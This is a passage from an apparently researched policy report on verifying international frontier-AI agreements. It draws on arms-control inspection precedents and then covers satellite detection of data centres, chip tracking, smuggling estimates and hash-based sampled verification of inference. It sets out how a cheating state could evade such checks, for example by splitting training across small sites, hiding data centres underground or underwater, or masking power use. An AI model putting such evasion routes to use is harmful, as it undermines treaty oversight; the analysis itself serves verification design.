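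The second requirement protects the inspected state. Inspectors who can detect a banned weapon may also learn where air defences are thin or how many permitted weapons exist. If they learn enough, their government may do better by attacking or building up its own forces than by keeping the agreement. This sets a maximum for τ. In the example, monitoring must be at least 0.44, so a maximum of 0.6 leaves a range of levels that work, while a maximum of 0.3 leaves none and the two states go without an agreement both would prefer.

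How much access a state can safely allow depends on what else inspectors would see. Fewer secrets are at risk in a civilian factory than on a military base. Inspectors need more access to check activities that resemble civilian work. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) warns that new technology does not always help, because tools for checking an agreement can also improve espionage.

Iraq in the 1990s is Coe and Vaynman's clearest case. The office responsible for hiding Saddam Hussein's weapons programmes also protected him personally, and the CIA had placed agents in inspection teams while the United States was trying to overthrow him. Saddam had suspended the programmes by 1996 but still obstructed inspectors, and Washington took the obstruction as evidence of weapons. Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspections of armies and air forces because its ministers feared that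 inspectors would discover how few supplies it had, and that France would then stop relying on Britain's promise of protection.

The theory fits these cases well, but it is easy to overuse. A government that simply wants to keep its weapons can also say it fears spies. Earlier scholars put more weight on domestic politics, and in 1963 American military chiefs wanted to keep testing for its own sake.

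### Missile factories in Votkinsk and Utah

The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty eliminated American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Compliance was difficult to check at the Soviet plant in Votkinsk, which had assembled the banned SS-20 and was still assembling the SS-25, a permitted missile with a similar first stage and canister.

The INF Treaty's solution was to have inspectors watch the plant's exits. In July 1988, 24 American inspectors moved to Votkinsk, then a closed city, according to the Federation of American Scientists' online history, *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*. The treaty allowed up to 30 to live there and monitor the gates around the clock for 13 years. They could patrol the perimeter but not enter the plant. They weighed and measured any vehicle big enough to carry a banned missile. An X-ray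 scanner then measured the missile's second stage inside its canister to distinguish an SS-20, whose second stage was 2.87 metres long, from an SS-25, whose second stage was 3.07 metres long. Eight times a year, the inspectors could have a canister opened and look inside.

The host kept many powers under the inspection protocol, which FAS also reproduces. It could reject any proposed resident inspector, examine the team's equipment on arrival and escort inspectors wherever they went. At other inspected sites, the host took the photographs itself with the inspectors' camera, and each side kept a copy. An American nurse at Votkinsk recalled living with 30 people on about 2.5 acres and asking a day ahead for permission to leave.

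The access was reciprocal. The United States had no plant assembling a missile that looked like a banned one, so it opened a former rocket-motor plant at Magna, Utah, which the Soviets had less need to watch. Both sides could also inspect other listed sites at short notice. The State Department's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty)* (1987) sets the quota at 20 inspections a year for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five and ten a year for the last five, or 185 in all.

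The United States first demanded inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised it could not accept Soviet inspectors on those terms. Coe and Vaynman find that Soviet leaders also changed their minds, concluding that the military objected more to hide bureaucratic waste than to protect Soviet power. The Soviet Union also stood to gain, because the treaty removed American missiles that had begun to arrive in western Europe in 1983.

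The arrangement survived a serious dispute. In March 1990, Soviet officials sent three missile railcars out of Votkinsk without letting the Americans X-ray them, because the two sides disagreed about how the scanner should operate. The American commander used a treaty right to have one canister opened, and the US secretary of state protested. Experts from both sides then spent five days at the plant and agreed on changes. The scanner was working by the end of the month, according to FAS. The treaty probably helped by giving inspectors another way to check the missiles while diplomats argued.

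The inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty had specified. When the United States accused Russia in 2014 of testing a banned missile, neither side had inspectors who could help settle the dispute, and the United States left the treaty in 2019. Russia has also withdrawn access before a treaty expired. A year after invading Ukraine, it suspended its participation in the transparency process of New START, a later nuclear treaty, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*.

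### Chemical plants and managed access

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, applies the same inspection rules to China, Russia, the United States and 190 other states. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) make routine visits to declared chemical plants. According to guidance from NACWC, India's national authority for the convention, the plant first has up to three hours to brief the inspectors on its activities, safety rules, access restrictions and confidentiality. The inspectors can then ask questions and examine records within their mandate.

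Any member can also demand a challenge inspection of any site, declared or not, in another member state. The accused state cannot refuse, although the OPCW's Executive Council can block the inspection with a three-quarters vote. The convention balances this right with managed access, which lets the host protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. The host can remove papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It can limit chemical analysis to whether banned substances are present, or ask inspectors to choose a sample of buildings at random. If it closes a room, it must make every reasonable effort to show in some other way that nothing illegal is inside.

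The challenge inspection is the most ambitious inspection right that all three powers have accepted. OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) confirms that no member has requested one since the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997. The United States publicly accused Iran of breaking the convention but did not ask for an inspection. After a chemical attack in Syria in 2018, the United States, Britain and France launched air strikes. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that they should have requested an inspection instead.

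States may hesitate to request an inspection of another state because finding nothing would embarrass the accuser and help the accused, who might also demand an inspection in return. They have found less confrontational options. The OPCW has sent special missions to Syria, and has worked in Britain, Germany, Malaysia and Ukraine on the use or threatened use of toxic chemicals. In several of these cases, the host government had asked for help.

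Disuse also makes the right harder to use. By May 2025, 51 members had not told the OPCW where an inspection team could enter their territory. A 1998 US law also weakens the right by letting the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security. The unused right may still deter some cheating, but it provides no evidence that managed access would work at a secret military site against the host's wishes.

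### Nuclear sites in China and Russia

Nuclear safeguards are checks by IAEA inspectors that civilian nuclear material has not gone into weapons. States without nuclear weapons must accept them under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The treaty lets China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States keep their weapons and does not require them to accept safeguards, but all five have made voluntary safeguards agreements. The Soviet Union's took effect in 1985 and China's in 1989.

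Each of these governments gives the IAEA a list of civilian facilities, and the agency chooses which to inspect. In China it has chosen a power reactor, a research reactor and a uranium enrichment plant with Russian centrifuges. In Russia it monitors a reserve of low-enriched uranium at Angarsk, in Siberia. Inspectors count and measure the material. The host protects its secrets mainly by leaving military sites off the list, and it can later remove a facility from the list.

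The agreements were meant to address a concern about fairness, after countries such as West Germany and Japan objected in the 1960s that inspections would burden only their industries. They show that China and Russia will admit international inspectors to nuclear plants. But they are a poor model for catching a government that cheats, because the host decides what inspectors may consider. An AI agency modelled on the IAEA, such as the one proposed in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024), would need stronger rights than these in the countries that matter most.

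Russia did explore more intrusive inspections with the United States and the IAEA between 1996 and 2002. They worked on equipment that would measure plutonium from dismantled weapons inside a sealed container and display only whether the plutonium passed. They developed prototypes but never put the system into use.

### Chinese audit papers in Hong Kong

American law requires the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect firms that audit companies listed in the United States. For more than a decade China refused to give the board unrestricted access to auditors' papers on Chinese companies, citing sovereignty and state secrets. An audit file can contain contracts with government agencies, customer data and details of a company's ties to the state.

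In 2020, Congress gave China a stronger reason to accept inspections by passing a law that would ban trading in a company's shares if the PCAOB could not inspect its auditor for three years in a row. This put about 200 Chinese companies at risk, including Alibaba. In August 2022, the PCAOB reached an agreement with China's securities regulator and finance ministry. It sent more than 30 staff to Hong Kong, where they spent nine weeks inspecting eight audits by KPMG Huazhen and PwC Hong Kong.

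The Americans chose which firms and audits to inspect, saw the papers without deletions and interviewed staff. They could view some personal data but not take it away. China's regulator stressed that the papers would reach the Americans through the Chinese authorities, whose officials would take part in the interviews. This let Washington emphasise its full access and Beijing its own role. Two weeks before the agreement, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and China Life, had announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. Whether or not that was the purpose, their departure put some potentially sensitive files beyond the PCAOB's future reach.

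In May 2023 the PCAOB reported serious deficiencies in seven of the eight audits it had inspected. China had let a foreign regulator choose what to examine and publish unwelcome results. In return, China gained a similar right on paper. Its securities regulator announced that each side could inspect relevant audit firms in the other's jurisdiction with the other's help.

### Export checks and source code

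The United States also checks what happens to sensitive goods after it exports them. In an end-use check, an American official visits the foreign buyer to confirm, for example, that a machine tool is where the buyer said it would be and is used for civilian work. Under a 2004 understanding, China's commerce ministry arranges these visits and sends its own officials along. The ministry can protect a site by delaying a visit, and has often done so.

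In October 2022 the US Commerce Department set deadlines for foreign governments to allow checks on companies that buy American exports. If a government prevented a check for 60 days, the company could go on a list that makes those exports harder to obtain. After another 60 days, it could move to a second list with much tighter restrictions. By mid-December about two dozen Chinese companies had passed checks and left the first list. Several Russian companies moved to the second because Moscow continued to block visits. The United States had already cut off most technology exports to Russia after the invasion of Ukraine, so refusing the checks put little further trade at risk.

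These checks cover only a small part of the trade. *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement*, from the American think tank IAPS, puts their number at about 1,500 a year worldwide, compared with millions of controlled items. The checks are also better at confirming that a known buyer has its goods than at finding smuggled ones.

In source-code review, a company shows its confidential code to a government that buys its products. Microsoft agreed to show Windows code to Russia and China in 2003 and opened a centre in Beijing for this in 2016. Officials can search the code for hidden functions in a controlled room but cannot take it away. Reuters reported in 2017 that Cisco, IBM and SAP had allowed similar reviews for Russia. Symantec refused, knowing it might lose sales, because it thought one testing laboratory was too close to the Russian state.

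Britain used the same method on a Chinese company. From 2010, security-cleared staff examined Huawei's equipment at a centre in Banbury that Huawei paid for and British officials helped to oversee. By 2018 they could give only limited assurance that the equipment was safe. They could not, for example, reliably show that the code they had read was the code running in British networks. AI inspectors would have the same trouble if a developer showed them one model and used another.

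These reviews provide little evidence about territorial control, because the inspecting government is often on its own territory. But they show that companies will expose commercial secrets to a rival power's officials when access to a large market depends on it.

### The biological weapons protocol

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans an entire class of weapons but has no inspectors. From 1995 to 2001, its members negotiated a protocol to add them. The draft would have required states to declare certain laboratories and factories, and an international team could have made randomly selected visits to them. It also provided for investigations when one member suspected another of a violation, with managed access, which lets the host limit what inspectors see.

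On 25 July 2001 the United States rejected the draft protocol. Its negotiator, Donald Mahley, argued that it would not make compliance easier to verify and would put national security and confidential business information at risk. In Coe and Vaynman's model, inspections can be both too weak and too intrusive, because the access needed to catch a cheat can exceed the access a host can safely give.

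This problem is severe in biology. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) studies how the military and civilian uses of a technology affect arms control. As Daley summarises it, a fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the factory around it may hold valuable secrets unrelated to weapons. American drug companies feared losing such secrets. The government had secrets too. The *New York Times* reported that September on classified biodefence projects, one of which had built a small germ factory from commercial parts to see whether terrorists could do the same.

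The technology only partly explains the failure. Daley also points to disputes about export controls, which some developing countries wanted to loosen and the United States wanted to keep. Other governments had reservations about the text, so it might have failed even with American support. But the United States ended the talks over the same kinds of secrets that it expects other governments to show inspectors.

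### Which conditions recur?

The cases share several conditions, but none of them has all five.

| Case | Same duties for both sides? | Fixed limit on visits? | Host escorts? | Neutral site? | Cost of refusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test-ban talks, 1963 | Yes | Disputed | Under negotiation | No | Low, since a partial ban was available |
| INF Treaty | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Loss of the missile deal |
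| Chemical inspections | Yes | For routine visits | Yes | No | Breach of the treaty |
| Nuclear safeguards in China and Russia | Similar offers by all five powers | No, but the host lists the sites | Yes | No | Low |
| Audit papers | Yes, on paper | No | Chinese officials took part | Partly | Loss of US stock listings |
| Export checks in China | No | No | Yes | No | Loss of US goods |
| Source-code review | No | By agreement | Company staff | Sometimes | Loss of sales |
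| Biological protocol, 2001 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Low for the United States |

Reciprocity helped the superpowers accept the INF Treaty, but the test-ban and biological weapons talks failed despite it, and China accepted American export checks without it. China therefore seems willing to accept unequal terms in some commercial matters, although it made a point of presenting the audit agreement as reciprocal. It might be less willing to do so in a security treaty, where one-sided inspections would look like those imposed on a defeated country.

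Quotas are useful mainly because they let a government work out in advance how much inspection it would face, although in 1963 the quota itself became the obstacle. Neutral ground is the rarest condition. Hong Kong is part of China, so it was neutral only in that the Americans did not have to work on the mainland. Inspection on neutral ground also suits documents better than sites such as missile plants, which cannot be moved.

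Hosts almost always keep some control over inspections. In every case that worked, the host or company could accompany the visitors, withhold some things from them or choose the place. Inspectors in these cases also had narrow questions to answer, such as how long a missile stage was or how good an audit was, so they could answer them without seeing everything else.

What governments stood to lose by refusing best explains when they changed their minds. China opened its companies' audit papers to inspection after Congress threatened the companies' listings, and it allowed more export checks once delay could mean its companies lost access to American technology. Russia faced the same export rule but had little trade left to protect, and it refused. The United States also felt able to refuse in 2001, when it believed it could manage without the biological protocol. A country that leads in frontier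 AI might feel the same about inspections of its data centres, unless its rivals could offer it something it wanted or it feared an unchecked race more than losing its secrets.

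## What can be checked about frontier AI from outside a country?

A hacker can build a cyber weapon on a laptop, but training a frontier AI model takes thousands of scarce chips, a building to house them and a great deal of electricity. This limits the comparison between the two, because counting items, measuring them against a threshold and tracing their sale work fairly well on chips but badly on code.

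Frontier AI is much more like malware once training ends, because the finished model is a file of numbers, called weights, that anyone who has it can copy just as easily. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, point out that small models already run on a laptop, so no satellite could find every copy. They suggest keeping the weights of powerful models inside a few closely guarded data centres, which works only if nobody has already stolen or published them. Observation from outside a country can therefore help verify a rule about large training runs, but can hardly verify a ban on possessing a model.

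### How many chips does a training run need?

The answer depends on four quantities:

chips = total operations ÷ (operations per second per chip × share of that speed achieved × seconds available)

A training run of 10²⁶ operations needs 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds on chips that can do 10¹⁵ operations a second and achieve 40 per cent of that in practice. Nvidia's H100, which came out in 2022, is roughly such a chip. To finish in 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, a developer needs about 29,000 chips. At 1.4 kilowatts each, including servers and cooling, they draw about 40 megawatts (MW).

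Newer chips make the site smaller. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the guide to a research organisation's database of AI data centres, most frontier training runs probably use 8-bit arithmetic. Nvidia's newer B200 does about 5 × 10¹⁵ such operations a second and draws about 2.5 kilowatts with servers and cooling. (Part of the gain comes from the lower precision, since an H100 is also about twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic.)

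Developers rarely publish the training compute of their leading models, so the table uses gpt-oss-120B, a 2025 OpenAI model somewhat behind the frontier. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate its training compute in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty that would prohibit training above 10²⁴ operations. Two other proposals set the limit at 10²⁷.

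| Training run | Operations | Chip | Chips for 100 days | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example run | 10²⁶ | Example chip | 29,000 | 40 MW |
| Example run | 10²⁶ | B200 | 5,800 | 14 MW |
| gpt-oss-120B | 5 × 10²⁴ | B200 | 290 | 0.7 MW |
| At the lowest proposed limit | 10²⁴ | B200 | 58 | 0.1 MW |
| At the highest proposed limit | 10²⁷ | B200 | 58,000 | 145 MW |

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that satellites reliably find sites above about 10 MW. A state that broke a limit of 10²⁷ would therefore need a site that satellites could find, unless it split the work between smaller sites. Breaking a limit of 10²⁴ would take fewer chips than Nvidia puts in one of its large server racks. A developer could also halve the number of chips by taking 200 days.

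### What do satellites see?

To find data centres, analysts look for cooling units, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation, which warehouses and factories rarely have together. The cooling equipment also indicates the site's size. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. It estimated that they could remove 210 MW of heat, almost exactly the figure in a permit. Epoch AI's power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 per cent of the time. It once calculated an impossible 1.5 GW for a Microsoft building because it had misidentified the type of cooler.

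Epoch AI relies mostly on commercial images and public documents. On 3 December 2026 it estimated that its database covered 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a plausible range of 30 to 79 per cent. Most of the sites are American, but the method also works in China. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a site in Inner Mongolia with 170 MW for computing equipment and the capacity of about 81,000 H100s. That estimate is based partly on the company's disclosures.

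Small sites are much harder to recognise. Koopmanschap and Barten explain that a 10 MW AI site fits in a building of about 2,000 square metres but needs cooling towers that normally serve far larger buildings. A 1 MW site can use the same kind of chiller as a hospital or supermarket, and a 0.1 MW site fits in a 12-metre container. Their 10 MW detection limit is based on a test of one image-recognition program, which found every site above that size and missed all four below it. Four sites are a very small sample, and intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites.

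Infrared cameras can detect waste heat. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, consider them promising because the heat is difficult to mask. But they list ways to evade detection, such as building underground or pumping the heat into a large body of water.

Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, examined the most extreme case, a data centre hidden on the seabed. They estimate that in a current faster than about 0.17 metres a second, even a 200 MW site would warm the water by less than 0.3°C, too little to stand out from natural variation. Building the site would be harder to hide, because only perhaps 20 to 30 ships in the world can lay the power cable. Repairs would also be a problem. When Meta trained a Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, unexpected faults interrupted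 the run 419 times in 54 days. Teague and colleagues conclude that a mine or an ordinary-looking industrial building would be a better hiding place.

### Permits and electricity records

American data center developers normally need air-quality permits for their diesel generators, and the applications often include blueprints and the number of buildings planned. Other governments may not publish comparable documents online. Company announcements help, but the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* records mismatches between the announcements and what was visible at sites in the United Arab Emirates and Tennessee.

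Electricity records would be more useful, because AI chips draw a steady load day and night while most commercial buildings do not. A foreign government would need the utility's cooperation to get these records, or would have to steal them. It would then have to rule out cryptocurrency mines, telephone exchanges and refrigerated warehouses, which also draw steady loads. A cheater could also put the chips inside a power plant, where their consumption is easier to disguise.

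There are many sites to search. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. The first range is probably too low, since it misses many Chinese sites. Hanso (2025) reports in *More Than Meets the AI* that China had 633 "hyperscale and large" data centres in 2023.

### Why can't an observer tell training from other work?

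Cooling equipment shows how much computing a site could do, but not what it is doing. The 29,000 chips in the example could train a model above the threshold in 100 days, but they would also give off heat if they were used to answer users' questions during that time.

Most data centres do little AI work. Scher and Thiergart cite a 2024 estimate that more than 80 per cent of data-centre electricity went to other computing. They rate satellite monitoring as highly feasible within a year, but warn that it cannot reliably distinguish AI sites from other data centres. The Federation of American Scientists' report acknowledges that satellite images cannot show the chips inside a building, but supports using them to check construction and roughly estimate capacity.

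Power use over time might hint at what a site is computing, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that it could identify the work if a government were trying to deceive observers. For example, an operator could run other jobs alongside the training to disguise its pattern. Outsiders often don't know who is using the chips either, because AI companies rent them in other companies' buildings under secret contracts. To learn what a site is computing, a checker needs records from the site or equipment inside it.

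### Following the chips

Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for buildings, because very few companies can make them. Taiwan's TSMC manufactures almost all the most advanced processors, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory these processors need, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the lithography machines used to produce them. Monitors at these companies could record each chip as it left the factory and follow it through packaging and sale to a data centre.

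Sales records can already be used to identify the owners of many AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten report that public estimates link 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to specific companies. They think further work could identify the owners of many of the rest, leaving around a million chips unaccounted for. However, a chip's location can't be determined from its ownership alone.

Tracking only new AI chips would quickly cover most of the world's AI computing power. According to Epoch AI, the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is doubling about every nine months. If that continued, chips sold after tracking began would provide about half of all AI computing power after nine months and three quarters after eighteen. But the older chips would still work, and a cheater would need only some of them.

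Smugglers can get chips past a weaker system. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, about a third of China's AI computing power. In principle, that is enough for more than 20 runs of 10²⁶ operations at once, although the chips went to many different buyers.

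The estimate is very uncertain, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Allegations in indictments and press reports add up to nearly 300,000, and Epoch AI had to guess how much smuggling went unnoticed. Epoch AI also looked at the Chinese resale market, where sellers operate fairly openly. CNAS (2025), an American think tank, found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces.

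Customs data can expose server smuggling after the fact. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The gap is consistent with smuggling, but it does not show who bought the servers or where they are housed.

These figures don't show that tracking would fail under a treaty. American officials were enforcing their own export rules against buyers in a country that had not agreed to them, and selling the restricted chips is legal in China. If China joined an agreement, its police and customs officers could help find missing chips. They could also ignore them if the government wanted a secret reserve.

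### Declarations and missing chips

Under the simplest declaration scheme Scher and Thiergart describe, each state would report the data centres that house AI chips, count the chips and update a register whenever chips moved or changed owners. They rate such a register as highly feasible within a year. The register alone would only provide transparency, but other governments could compare it with manufacturers' sales records.

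Suppose those records show that a country received a million H100s, but the country declares 970,000. The missing 30,000 are 3 per cent of the total, but they could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in 100 days. Or they might be broken, in storage or in another country.

Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud provider, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips since 2023, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Press reports suggested that the rest had gone to China, though under Epoch AI's model it is possible that none did.

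*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats the search for hidden data centres as a separate task from checking declared ones. Even perfect monitoring of declared sites would reveal little about a secret one. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that, as the permitted amount of computing falls, this search will fail before other parts of verification. They cannot rule out that a state could conceal a site with the capacity of 10,000 to 100,000 H100 chips, although a site at the upper end would be difficult to hide.

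States would also have to agree on what to declare. A rule covering every data centre above 5 MW would include some that run governments' classified networks. Scher and Thiergart therefore prefer to count only AI chips. They advise governments not to put these chips in sensitive military facilities, though governments that want AI for their armed forces may well ignore that advice.

### Smaller sites and better algorithms

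A government could try to hide a training run by splitting it among several data centres. Scher and Thiergart describe 20 data centres with 5,000 H100s each. Each would draw about 6 MW, as much as roughly 5,500 American homes but too little for satellites to detect reliably. Even if splitting the run made it 30 per cent more expensive, a determined government could afford it. MIRI's *Summary* of their work warns that monitoring only the largest data centres would encourage governments to split runs this way.

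Progress in computing also makes violations harder to detect. Scher and Thiergart cite estimates that, each year, better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of ability to about a third, and chips do about 1.6 times as much work per watt. If both trends continued for two years, a developer could use less than 2 MW to match a model that takes 40 MW to train today. The new run would use about 10²⁵ operations, so a fixed limit of 10²⁶ would permit it. Negotiators would have to keep lowering the limit, and each reduction would bring smaller, less visible sites within the rules.

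A projection for an existing data centre reflects the change in hardware. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* projects that the site's computing capacity will rise from the equivalent of 199,000 H100s to 904,000 by 2028, while the power for its computing equipment rises only from 237 to 395 MW.

The largest AI data centers are becoming easier to see as they grow. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and the record for power every ten months since mid-2024. A developer probably needs an enormous site to lead the world, but may not need one to reach last year's level. Outside observation is therefore better suited to checking a rule against moving far ahead of everyone else than a rule against reaching a fixed level of ability.

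### What can intelligence add?

Spies and informants can reveal things that satellites cannot detect, such as an order to train a model in secret. Wasil and colleagues suggest paying whistleblowers and protecting them across borders. They cite an American programme that gives people who report securities violations 10 to 30 per cent of the resulting penalties. A secret AI project could keep its staff small to reduce the risk of leaks, though large clusters take many people to run. An engineer who informed on a state project would also risk far more than an American banker who reports a securities violation.

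Banks can look for unusual purchases of AI hardware, which a cheater could disguise with shell companies.

Baker and colleagues list national intelligence as one of six possible layers of verification and treat satellite images only as a supplement. A government can collect intelligence without the other side's consent, but Baker and colleagues consider its effectiveness unclear and note that third parties would struggle to verify the findings. The same difficulty undermined accusations in the cyber talks. Intelligence would probably be more useful for choosing where to look than for proving a breach, because a government could name a suspicious building without revealing its source.

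### Which sovereignty interests are at stake?

Checking satellite images and sales records does not affect a state's control of its territory, since nobody enters the country. States have accepted such checks before. The first nuclear arms control treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union relied on national technical means alone, according to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023). Parties to an AI agreement could promise not to interfere with each other's satellites, and perhaps not to hide cooling equipment under a roof.

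Some outside methods are much more intrusive, such as hacking a power company for its records. Teague and colleagues calculate that underwater microphones would probably have to be within 5 to 20 kilometres of a seabed data centre, usually inside the host's territorial waters.

These checks put state secrets at moderate risk. A photograph reveals roughly how large a military data centre is, but states have long tolerated photographs of their bases. An exact count of military AI chips would be more sensitive. Companies might object that sales records show competitors how fast they are expanding, although analysts already publish estimates of this. The checks hardly affect control of information, though a government that restricts its citizens' speech would dislike foreign rewards for informants.

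The most serious objections concern technological independence and equal standing. The United States and its partners control most of the chip supply chain. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, mainly because it lacks memory. China would therefore depend on foreign companies for much of the evidence about both countries' chips. That evidence could also help the United States enforce its export controls, so China might want those controls loosened before agreeing to help trace chips. If Chinese production grows, the United States will also need records from Chinese factories.

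Satellite images are easier to share than sales records. Commercial images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre, so a state without its own satellites can buy pictures of a site it suspects. An international body could buy them for all its members, and the IAEA already uses satellite images to plan inspections. But Brazil or China could not learn from pictures how many chips Nvidia had delivered to American companies. They would need the United States to open its industry's sales records.

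## How could a data centre be checked without exposing its secrets?

The records that show what a data centre's chips did also contain customers' conversations, the weights of valuable models and perhaps military work. Engineers have designed checks in which computers inside the building examine a random sample of the records and send out only a verdict. No government is known to use such a system, and the 2026 tests covered components separately, mostly on a handful of chips.

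Such a check could make cheating more likely to be caught while revealing very little else, which would ease the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe.

### One data centre, step by step

Suppose the operator of the 29,000-chip data centre in the earlier example declares that for 100 days the chips only answered users' questions, and that every answer came from a model that had passed the agreed safety tests. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya sets out how a rival government could check such a claim. Cankaya, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organisation, assumes that the operator's government wants to cheat and that the inspectors' government wants to steal the data centre's secrets.

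The inspectors first need evidence that the operator cannot rewrite later. On every link between the chips and the outside world, they install a network tap, a device that copies the traffic on a cable. The copying part can be two glass fibres fused together so that some of the light passes into the second fibre. It contains no electronics, and both sides can examine it under a microscope for tampering.

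The tap then turns each slice of traffic into a hash, a short code that a public formula calculates from any file. Changing one letter of the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody can feasibly reconstruct a long file from its hash. The operator keeps the traffic records, and only the hashes go to the inspectors' government. If anyone altered a record afterwards, it would no longer match its hash. The operator also receives a copy of everything the tap sends out, and can calculate the same hashes to confirm that the tap is not leaking secrets.

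The operator also writes a manifest listing what each slice contains. For example, the operator might record that a slice holds model A's answer to a particular request, produced with certain settings. Here, a segment is a slice of traffic together with its manifest entry.

Weeks or months later, the inspectors choose segments at random and send the hashes of those segments back to the building. The operator must load the matching records into a trusted cluster, a small group of computers that both sides guard. Baker and colleagues suggest that the inspectors supply and run these computers while the host controls the space around them, so it can limit the cables, block radio signals and check people on their way out. In Cankaya's version, each side brings its own computers, since rivals are unlikely ever to trust the same chip.

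The computers check that the records match the hashes. In a step called re-computation, they then rerun the original request on the declared model and compare the new answer with the recorded one. They can also compare the model's hash with the one that inspectors recorded when it passed its safety tests. The British reviewers of Huawei's equipment could not reliably confirm in this way that the software in use was the software they had examined.

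If both sides' computers agree, the only thing that leaves the data centre is a pass or fail result, and 3,000 such results contain less information than a short email.

An operator that cannot produce a record matching its hash fails the check outright. If the record matches but the re-run gives a different answer, the manifest may be false or the equipment faulty, so the parties would have to investigate. They would also investigate if the two sides' computers disagreed, and in that case no verdict would leave the building. A dishonest device could send out information one bit at a time through deliberate faults, so the parties would need to agree on how many faults to tolerate.

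### How many segments would inspectors have to check?

If a share f of the segments is falsely declared and inspectors check n of them at random, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

Each check misses with probability 1 − f, and the cheater escapes only if every check misses.

| Share falsely declared | Segments checked | Chance of catching at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 58 | 44% |
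| 1% | 300 | 95% |
| 0.1% | 300 | 26% |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 95% |

The 44 per cent in the first row is the level of monitoring that deterred cheating in the earlier illustration of Coe and Vaynman's model. The formula does not depend on the total number of segments, so 3,000 checks work as well for a trillion segments as for a million.

Inspectors can detect large violations with very few checks. If a company secretly served an untested model to 30 per cent of its users, ten checks would catch it 97 per cent of the time. This method suits the sample rule, which concerns wide deployment, but not a rule against ever helping anyone to build a weapon. If one answer in a million were forbidden, inspectors would need about three million checks to have a 95 per cent chance of finding one.

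The formula assumes that the operator cannot predict which segments the inspectors will choose, and that re-computation always exposes a false segment. If re-computation exposed only half of the false segments, inspectors would need about 600 checks in the second row instead of 300.

False alarms are a more awkward problem. If technical errors made one in 1,000 honest segments fail, a round of 3,000 checks would produce about three failures that looked like cheating. A party that had cheated could also blame a malfunction. Cankaya wants the parties to measure typical errors beforehand and agree on stages of investigation, each requiring more disclosure than the last. The paper does not specify the stages, and choosing them is partly a political question.

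### Does a re-run give the same answer?

AI chips round their results, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. With three significant digits, adding 0.004 to 1.00 twice leaves 1.00, but adding the two 0.004s together first gives 1.01. Many engineers have treated these differences as random noise. An operator could use that noise as an excuse for an answer that does not match.

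Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that most of the noise is predictable. On rented Nvidia chips, repeated runs matched bit for bit when the chip model, software, number format and number of requests processed together stayed the same. The exceptions came from routines, now rare, that add numbers in whatever order they arrive. An operator would mainly have to record how many requests the chips processed at each step.

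Cankaya also wrote a program that imitates several kinds of Nvidia chip on an ordinary processor, and it reproduced a full pass through a model with four billion parameters. Inspectors might therefore not need the same chips as the operator. However, the method would be slow, and an expert whom Baker and colleagues interviewed estimated that imitating AI chips costs around 10,000 times as much as using them, so it would be practical only for very small samples.

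Training is harder to repeat exactly, because thousands of chips constantly exchange results. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang report in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that making training repeatable added an overhead of 1.6 to 8.2 per cent for a seven-billion-parameter model on eight H100 chips. One common way of dividing a large model among chips still becomes much slower when made repeatable.

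### What taps miss, and what electricity can add

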